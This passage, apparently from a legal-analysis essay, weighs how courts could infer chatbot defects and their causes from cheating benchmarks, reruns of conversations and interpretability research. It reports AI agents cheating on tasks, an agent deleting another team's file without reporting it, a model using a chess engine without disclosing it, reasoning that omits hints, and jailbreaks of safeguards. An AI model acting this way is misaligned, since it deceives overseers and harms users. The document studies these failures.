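The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each agent cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

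GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Faisal reports that Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

### Whether the gaps show that failures are avoidable

A developer whose agent cheats in more than half of its runs can hardly call cheating inevitable when a competitor's agent almost never does it. A small change to the instructions can sometimes greatly reduce cheating. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made cheating more common in four.

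The gaps are weaker evidence of what any one developer could have done. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and nobody has shown that a model at Flash's price could match Astra. The comparison is also unfair if the better method wasn't available when the developer released its model. An improvement may also have drawbacks that the test doesn't measure. For example, a model can avoid wrong answers by answering fewer questions.

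The two tests also rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate but guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Different developers have reduced different failures, which is weaker evidence that one developer could have eliminated both. A plaintiff should therefore compare models on the failure that caused the harm. Neither test measures how often chatbots encourage suicide, so the family would need a separate comparison.

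Astra still cheated occasionally, and a person harmed in one of those runs could not point to a competitor that did better. That person would have to argue that even 0.8% was too high, or that the kind of cheating that harmed them was easy to prevent.

### Running the model again

The judges had to rely on their general knowledge of barrels because nobody could have put Boadle's barrel back in the warehouse 10,000 times to see how often it fell. An expert with access to a model can run thousands of similar conversations and count the failures, though this differs from rerunning the conversation in dispute.

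Repeated testing can reveal a defect that a single error can't. If the cook's expert asks the chatbot 1,000 questions about storing food, a model with a 10% error rate will give about 100 wrong answers, and a model with a 20% error rate will give about 200. Chance will rarely change either total by more than 30. One wrong answer raised the probability of the defect from 1% to 2%, but 200 wrong answers out of 1,000 would make the defect almost certain.

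Suppose the suicide victim's family starts with the 91% chance of a defect from the first invented case. Their expert runs 50,000 conversations representative of the chatbot's ordinary use. A defective model would encourage suicide in about five of them, and a sound one would almost certainly never do it. If the expert finds no such reply, the chance of a defect falls to about 6%. If the expert finds five, a defect is nearly certain even if only 0.01% of models are defective. The two sides would no longer need to agree on how common defects are, the number they were least likely to know.

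Very low rates are harder to establish. If a tester sees no failures in a given number of independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that its model encourages suicide in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. If each conversation cost five cents, an invented figure, those 30 million would cost $1.5 million, and the family's 50,000 would cost $2,500. Conversations that simulate weeks of messages would cost more, and testing only simulated users in distress would require fewer runs.

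Small differences between models can also be due to chance. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported how often five models cheated on cybersecurity tests. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives the counts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). If the runs were independent, a gap of 13 runs could easily arise between two models that were equally likely to cheat.

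Measuring a failure rate also requires recognising each failure. AISI used a language model to review the agents' actions, and treats its figures as minimums because the reviewer may miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This would be difficult in conversations about suicide, where a reply may be harmful because of its tone or what the user said an hour earlier. The parties' experts could therefore calculate different rates from the same transcripts.

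### What a failure rate leaves open

A court cannot determine whether a product is defective from its rate of harmful outputs alone, even if that rate is measured perfectly. If a model encourages suicide in 1 of every 10,000 conversations with suicidal users, the court still has to decide, under the risk-utility or the consumer-expectations test, whether that is too often.

People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess program available on the computer and didn't disclose this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. The first result could be seen as cheating or as a reasonable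 reading of ambiguous instructions. The model's failure to mention the program suggests cheating, but the second experiment shows that its behaviour depended heavily on the wording. A court could find the same behaviour defective in a product sold for supervised chess examinations but unobjectionable in a general assistant.

A high error rate may not show that a defect caused the particular output either. If a defect doubles a model's error rate from 10% to 20%, a sound model would have made about half as many errors. Even if the cook proved the defect, the chance that it caused the food poisoning would be only about even. If a defect instead makes flagrant replies 1,000 times more common, it causes about 999 in 1,000 of the defective model's flagrant replies.

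## Ruling out the user, the deployer and chance as causes

A family that proves a chatbot encourages suicide unusually often still has to link that tendency to a particular conversation, which the user, the deployer and others may have influenced. Both doctrines require the family to rule out other causes, but under Section 3 those causes prevent the inference of a defect only if they were solely responsible. A user's prompt can therefore contribute to a harmful reply without defeating a product liability claim.

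### Who controls each possible cause

Before a chatbot replies, software assembles all the text the model will read, and the user sees only part of it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, lists hidden instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls as parts of this text. The deployer's standing instructions are called the system prompt. The deployer may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples.

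| Possible cause | Who controls it | Record that would show its role |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages, including attempts to get round safeguards | The user, though the companies decide how the system responds | The full transcript, with times, uploaded files and refused requests |
| System prompt | Usually the deployer | The exact instructions in force for each reply |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever did the extra training | The training examples, and copies of the model from before and after |
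| Connected tools and retrieved text | The deployer chooses the sources, and outsiders often write the text | Everything each tool returned, word for word |
| Later updates | The company that runs the model | The model version behind each reply, and an archived copy |
| Random sampling | The developer or deployer chooses the settings, but nobody chooses the result | The settings and, if the system used one, the starting value for its random numbers |

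A family that sues both the developer and the deployer may not need to separate their contributions, because courts have loosened the exclusive control requirement. But if it sues only the developer, it has to show that the deployer's instructions and fine-tuning did not cause the reply.

Harmful words in a chatbot's reply can come from a third party whose text it retrieved. Suppose the chatbot searched the web and repeated a forum post praising suicide. A stranger wrote the post, but the companies let the model read it and repeat it. A log of the final reply alone would not show where the words came from, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording every step, including tool outputs and any safety filter decisions.

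Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing for CLM, expects manufacturers to argue that a model was safe when they sold it and changed later because of inputs outside their control. This argument fits a model that keeps learning from its users. But most chatbots change only when a company replaces the model, its instructions or the software around it, so a dangerous update would usually be the company's doing.

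### Why the same prompt can give different replies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%. The software then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text the model uses to calculate the next probabilities, so one different word early on can lead to a different reply.

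The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed. With the same seed, text, model and calculations, the software produces the same reply. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Identical prompts should then get identical replies, but in practice they often don't.

Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is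 busy. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks.

He's team asked the language model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. The replies first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were identical.

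The fix slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for people who run models on their own servers, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still warns that the same prompt can give different text at a temperature of zero.

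Rounding is a poor excuse for a flagrant reply, however. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured its effect on the probabilities of individual tokens and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Server load therefore matters mostly when the model already gives more than one option a substantial probability. If one of those options is to encourage a suicide, the chatbot has a problem that reducing the load would not fix.

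### Whether chance is a cause at all

The random draw that selects a chatbot's words can choose only from the probabilities that the model has calculated. If a chatbot has a 3% chance of encouraging suicide at some point in a conversation, the model and the text it has read determine that 3%, and the random number determines only whether it happens this time. A developer who says the family was simply unlucky therefore leaves out the model's part in the harm. Similarly, a weak bottle breaks because the glass is weak, even if chance decides which day it breaks.

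The companies also decide how much chance can affect a reply. Besides lowering the temperature, they can exclude the least likely tokens from the draw. In the four-token example, a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total of 95% would remove the fourth token. Such a rule can't reliably block harmful replies, because each word in them may be quite likely given the words before it, but the companies alone chose the settings.

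Even a model without a defect might occasionally give the same reply, but the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule already accounts for that. A court that also treated chance as a separate alternative cause would count chance twice.

### Rerunning the conversation

Because an AI's replies vary, rerunning a conversation once shows very little. An expert who reruns it thousands of times can estimate how likely the harmful reply was, then change one element at a time to find out what made it likely.

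The expert first restores the full input that produced the harmful reply, along with the model version and settings. Suppose the man had asked the chatbot to be blunt, the deployer had instructed it in the system prompt never to contradict users, and the developer had updated the model a week earlier. In this example, with invented numbers, the expert generates 10,000 replies under each of five conditions, and reviewers mark the harmful ones without knowing which condition produced them.

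| Condition | Harmful replies in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Conversation as logged | 300 |
| Without the user's request to be blunt | 270 |
| With a neutral system prompt | 15 |
| With the previous model version | 20 |
| With a neutral system prompt and the previous version | 10 |

The user's request made little or no difference. The chatbot encouraged suicide 270 times without the request, and a gap of 30 could easily be due to chance. This largely rules out the request as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other things the man wrote.

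Replacing the system prompt with a neutral one removed 285 of the 300 harmful replies, so there is at least a 95% chance that the replacement would have prevented this particular reply. The developer can't simply blame the deployer, though, because the same system prompt produced only 20 harmful replies with the previous model version. The high rate needed both the prompt and the update. Removing either one cuts the rate by more than 90%, so the two reductions add up to far more than 100% and a court can't use them as shares of the blame. The deployer might argue that its prompt was safe until the developer changed the model, and the developer might answer that it had warned deployers against such prompts.

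These counts would not prove that the update was a defect, since the new version might be much safer in other conversations. They also would not prove that either company was careless, or show what happened inside the model or whether the reply caused the man's death.

If the expert reran the logged conversation 10,000 times and got no harmful replies, the result would be hard to interpret. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or the expert might have failed to restore an important part of the original setup. With the original seed and matching calculations, the expert might reproduce the harmful reply word for word. That would be good evidence that the records were complete, but it would not identify the cause.

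Long conversations raise a harder problem. An expert who restores the text just before the final reply keeps everything the chatbot wrote in the preceding weeks. If those earlier messages deepened the man's despair, the test treats the chatbot's influence as part of the background. The expert could start from an earlier point, but the chatbot's replies would then differ, and someone would have to guess how the man would have answered. Simulated users can help, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but simulated users can't show what this man would have written.

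*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that the user's and the system's contributions are often impossible to separate, and proposes replacing inquiries into causation with strict liability or no-fault compensation. Nobody can neatly divide a month of conversation into the user's part and the system's, but a court doesn't always need to. If a harmful reply remains common after the expert removes the user's most provocative messages, the family has good evidence against the claim that he provoked it.

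### What can defeat the test

A transcript saved from the user's screen is not enough, because it omits the system prompt and other hidden text. The model may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that companies may silently put a new version behind the same name. OpenAI offers software developers an identifier called a system fingerprint, which helps them notice such changes but doesn't give them access to the old model. The AI company may still have a retired model in its archive, and a court could order the company to restore it. If nobody kept a copy, the expert can only test a successor, which may behave quite differently.

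Memory features add to the difficulty because some chatbots store notes about a user and use them in later conversations. The expert then needs the notes as they stood on the day of the harmful reply. Even without stored notes, the last conversation may not show the whole pattern. Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). An expert who reran only one session could miss how the theme developed.

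Ramos advises manufacturers to log every decision and its inputs, because a record of safe performance helps them in court. Having no such log may not help a company, as Toyota found in the St. John case, but the family will still need other evidence of how the model behaves.

### OpenAI's misuse defence

In November 2025 OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit by arguing, in a filing quoted by Futurism, that Adam Raine's death was caused in whole or in part by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Only some of the reasons OpenAI gave concern why ChatGPT wrote what it did.

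Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. If true, this is evidence about what caused his death, but it does not explain the chatbot's replies. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which, according to TechSpot, prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm. But a prohibited use can still be foreseeable, and companies tend to write such rules because they expect some people to break them.

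The argument about circumvention is stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings. A model without a defect might answer a question that looks innocent, so disguise could explain some of the replies.

The family's lawyer responds that OpenAI's own Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, required ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint says OpenAI could detect and stop such conversations, as it already did with requests for copyrighted material. If OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages, as the family alleges, any disguise was far from complete.

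Fortune (2025) also reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The context of each message matters more than these totals, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

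Even if Raine disguised his intentions, that would not rule out a defect if the misuse was foreseeable. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Other misuse may reduce the damages. A developer that trains its model to resist disguised requests expects to receive them. It may still argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone could reasonably make them, but that is a defence of the design and does not show that the user was the only cause.

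An expert could test part of the misuse defence by rerunning the conversation without the disguised requests. If harmful replies were still common, circumvention would not explain them. If they disappeared, a jury would have to consider how much effort the user had made to get around the safeguard. A safeguard is easier to call defective if it fails when a distressed teenager says he is asking for a story than if it fails only after a skilled and persistent attack.

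OpenAI has made a different argument about foreseeability in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be a good answer to a claim that it should have warned somebody about him, but a malfunction claim depends more on whether the company could foresee that kind of conversation than on whether it knew one user's plans. A California court has grouped many of the ChatGPT mental-health cases into one proceeding, and the families were still waiting for an answer on OpenAI's liability when KQED reported on them on 1 December 2026.

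### Openly released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it with their own instructions. A company that hosts the model may also compress it to save money, which can change its replies. The developer controls only the version it released, so a family that sues the developer has more causes to rule out.

An expert can first compare the weights of the copy that produced the harmful reply with those of the published model. If they match, nobody has retrained the copy, although its system prompt or settings may still explain the reply. If they differ, the expert can run the same conversation many times on both. Suppose the modified copy encourages suicide in 300 of 10,000 runs and the original does so in two. The modification is then almost certainly responsible, and the inference against the original developer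 fails. Years of repairs similarly weakened Coates's case against Ford. If the original instead encourages suicide in 290 runs, the modification made little difference.

The family could still challenge the decision to publish a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove, and that claim would not require inferring a defect from the harmful reply. Under the EU's new directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, so it may not cover some developers of open models.

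Openly released models are easier to obtain for testing, because the family's experts can run them without the developer's permission and the developer can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. But someone who runs a modified model at home may keep no record of its system prompt or settings, and there may be no deployer to ask for one.

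## What interpretability can establish about why a model produced an output

An expert with a copy of the model can rerun the conversation, record every number the model calculates while producing a harmful reply, and switch off parts of the model to see whether the reply changes. Interpretability researchers use these methods to explain outputs. If they could do so reliably, the family in the chatbot case might have direct proof of the cause and not need an inference. Whether researchers can explain outputs reliably depends partly on what kind of explanation a court wants.

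### Four answers to "why"

Suppose the chatbot told the man that his family would be better off without him. The question of why it wrote that could have four correct answers.

| Kind of answer | Example | How an expert would look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The deployer's instructions told the chatbot never to contradict users | Rerun the conversation without the instructions |
| Internal mechanism | Activity that represents agreeing with the user outweighed activity that represents a crisis | Trace and alter the model's calculations |
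| Training | The developer rewarded replies that users rated highly, and users liked agreement | Compare earlier versions of the model, or retrain it without the ratings |
| Developer's decision | Managers released the model without testing for excessive agreement | Read emails and test reports, and question the managers |

A finding of breach depends on the developer's decision. The input, the mechanism and the training are relevant to breach only if they help show what a careful developer would have known or done.

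Proving a design defect does not strictly require any of the four. Under the consumer-expectations test, the family needs evidence of how dangerously the chatbot behaved, and under the risk-utility test, it needs evidence of a better design. Evidence of how training went wrong could prove a manufacturing defect if it showed that the model departed from its intended design, for example because a software bug caused the developer to train it on the wrong file.

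Causation requires that the defect caused the reply and that the reply caused the death. Researchers can test the first link by changing the input or the model and rerunning the conversation. They cannot establish the second by studying the model, because it depends on how the reply affected the man.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reviewed when American law requires people to explain themselves and found that the explanation usually has to show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. Courts seldom ask people for the mechanism behind a decision. If an applicant suspects that a lending system took race into account, an expert can submit the same application with only the race changed. A different result would be a legally sufficient explanation, even if nobody knew how the system worked.

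Weeks of conversation, unlike a loan application, don't contain a short list of named facts to change. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems may have difficulty providing explanations when the relevant factors emerge only during a lawsuit. In the chatbot case, the parties might disagree about whether to test the man's despair, his sarcasm or the chatbot's own earlier messages, and an expert can't delete any of these as a single item.

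### How researchers build an attribution graph

The best-known way to look for the mechanism behind a single output is to build an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contributed to the output and how they influenced each other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

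The researchers first built a readable substitute for part of the model. A single neuron in a language model often has several unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains little. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas, and the researchers labeled them by reading passages that activate them. Where the substitute's results differed from the original's, they added the difference back as an error term, which they could not interpret.

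Next, they traced how the active features affected each other and the output. For a single prompt, the calculation is simple:

contribution = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

In an example with invented numbers, a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature. A connection of −0.5 would subtract 2. The calculation is this simple because the researchers hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words.

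The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers pruned features and connections that contributed little and grouped related features by hand. In the Dallas example, they found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They also found a shortcut that ran alongside these steps.

The researchers then checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". An expert witness would need similar checks, because the graph describes the substitute model and is only a hypothesis about the model the company sold.

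### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a false answer. When they asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he had not written.

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that normally prevents Haiku from inventing answers. When Haiku answers questions as an assistant, features that promote replies like "I can't answer" are active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features. The name Michael Jordan strongly activates the familiar-name features, so Haiku answers "Basketball" when someone asks which sport he plays. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not strongly activate them, so Haiku replies that it has no record of him.

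Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly. Haiku had enough information to recognise the name but apparently not enough to name a paper correctly. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, Haiku eventually declined to answer. Haiku normally responded that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of the research team, but it invented one when the researchers activated the known-answer features.

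The evidence is limited because the researchers had to change the features far more than ordinary prompts do, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Even a complete account would not show that Haiku was defective. The features that let it invent a paper also let it answer correctly about Jordan. If Anthropic retrained Haiku so that familiar names suppressed refusals less, the model would probably invent fewer papers but also decline more questions it could have answered. Judging whether Anthropic chose a bad tradeoff would require error rates and a comparison with other designs, which an attribution graph does not provide.

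### How often the method works

The Karpathy example is a success that the researchers chose to publish. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful cases covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, the substitute model matched the original model's output in about half of cases.

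A researcher who can't interpret a graph can try another prompt, but the family's expert has to explain the conversation that preceded the death. Each graph also starts from one token of the output, so the expert would have to choose which word of the reply to trace. Thousands of words from weeks of earlier messages might have contributed to that word.

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. The first graphs left attention patterns unexplained, but Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a way to explain them in terms of features too. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling and grouping that people had done by hand. They found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, that were responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. This is closer to the chatbot case than a wrong citation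 is, but the researchers already knew that the jailbreak had triggered the advice, whereas the family may not know what triggered the chatbot's output.

Other methods could help a court decide whether the developer or the deployer was responsible. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether an answer came from text in the prompt or from what the model had learned in training. If a chatbot gave the cook a wrong storage time, the answer might have come from a document that the deployer supplied. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) reports that when chatbots answer from such documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs than unfaithful ones. A program can use that difference to flag a doubtful answer. The flag would be evidence that the answer was unreliable, which the cook already knows, but it would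 not identify who was responsible.

### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a different approach. One network describes a model's internal activity in ordinary words, and another tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description presumably contains much of the information in the original activity.

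The method occasionally finds things that other tools miss. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained badly. Without seeing the training data, agents that could read the descriptions identified the underlying cause in 12% of runs. Agents that only talked to the model, or used an older feature-based tool, almost never did.

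Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports an experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the describing network started with entirely implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet the reconstruction was nearly as accurate as with a sensible starting point. A lawyer could show a jury a fluent paragraph about what a chatbot was "thinking", and the jury would have no way to tell if it was wrong.

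Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested such tools more rigorously. Their system looked for odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and sampled 30 responses each time to see whether the behaviour changed. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to have caused a model's coding mistake. If so, renaming the parameters would prevent it. The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity.

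None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included descriptions of both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally check them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools may do better on deliberate deception, which could have a clearer internal signature. For now, an expert with a limited budget would probably learn more from rerunning an edited conversation than from reading the model's internal activity.

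### Competing explanations of one behaviour

A developer's expert and a family's expert could examine the same model competently and find different mechanisms. A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce a behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

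Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. That made about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with each other. In further experiments, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which were still tiny. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. The researchers cautioned that language models might be different.

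Later studies found the same problem in real language models, though mostly small ones. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considered the EU AI Act's requirement that technical documentation for high-risk systems describe their general logic. Mahale used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and the standard task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To find the circuit responsible, an analyst must choose a search method, a way of disabling parts of the model and a measure of success, among other settings. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations, using only already published options.

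Fewer than half of the combinations produced a usable circuit. Mahale summarised each of those circuits in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers. Two analysts who picked their settings at random would have made different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement, the circuit lay mainly in the early layers, and in the next most common, it lay mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

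Agreeing on some of the settings would reduce disagreement. When the analysts used the same measure of success, the rate fell to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, it fell to about 27%, against 38% for random circuits. This suggests the method finds something real, but a court would have reason to worry if two careful experts contradicted each other even a quarter of the time.

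Different circuits may still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones. In all but the smallest model, a shared core did at least 99% as well as the full circuits. If this holds for a harmful reply, two experts with different circuit diagrams may still agree about how the model produced it. But Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits behaved alike and found almost no agreement beyond chance, so an expert has to check each case.

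A model may also contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits in language models that barely overlap but reproduce the same behaviour, and argues that each is still causally relevant. When two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, courts generally treat both as causes. Similarly, a mechanism may count as a cause of a harmful reply even if the chatbot would have written the same thing without it. A developer would have even less basis for denying this if both mechanisms were in its own model.

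Whether an output has a unique explanation also seems to depend on how confident the model was. In November 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reported tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A chatbot that encourages suicide in 3% of reruns has several likely replies, so its harmful reply may be among the harder outputs to explain uniquely. The paper also found that two standard ways of disabling neurons gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

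### Whether a model's written reasoning can explain its answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments with planted hints suggest that courts should be cautious about treating that text as a full account of why a model gave its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions, some of which included a hint about the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

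A model can also write out reasoning that it did not use to reach its answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a case in which Claude's written steps looked like an ordinary solution, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from a user's hint.

Both models in the hint experiment are now old, and researchers have since tried to measure and correct the problem. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates omissions, where a model fails to report information that influenced its answer, from false attributions, where it reports information that did not. In an invented example, an extra document influences 200 of a model's 1,000 answers. The model mentions the document in 150 of those 200, an omission rate of 25%. It also mentions the document in 80 of the other 800, a false-attribution rate of 10%. Its score is one minus the average of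 the two rates, or 82.5%. A model that always denied using the document would be right about 800 of the 1,000 answers but would score 50%.

False attribution could matter in a case like Raine's. If the model's reasoning included a statement that it was answering because the user had asked for a story, OpenAI could cite this as evidence that the user had disguised his intentions. The statement might be accurate, but the model might also have given the same reply if he hadn't asked for a story.

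Training can make these reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models also became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, even though their training included no hints. Another possible check is to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this with attribution graphs, so its check depends on the graphs being accurate.

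### Tracing an output to the training data

The most direct way to find out whether some training data caused a harmful reply is to train the model again without that data. For a leading model this is prohibitively expensive, and the developer might have to do it several times to rule out chance. Influence functions are a cheaper way to estimate how the model would have changed without a given document. But a reply may depend slightly on millions of documents, so removing any one would change almost nothing.

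*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* varies the text around a prompt many times to find the words that trigger a false statement, then looks for matching associations in the training data. It proposes that models make things up when a common but false association outweighs a correct one. If so, a pattern spread over thousands of individually harmless web pages may cause a false statement, and a court could hardly blame the developer for including any particular page.

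Developers have traced some failures to later training, which involves much less data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, a description of its internal activity indicated that it had taken an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker. According to The Decoder, researchers guessed that some training examples paired English prompts with foreign-language replies, and later confirmed that such examples existed. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the method used to produce the description helped find them.

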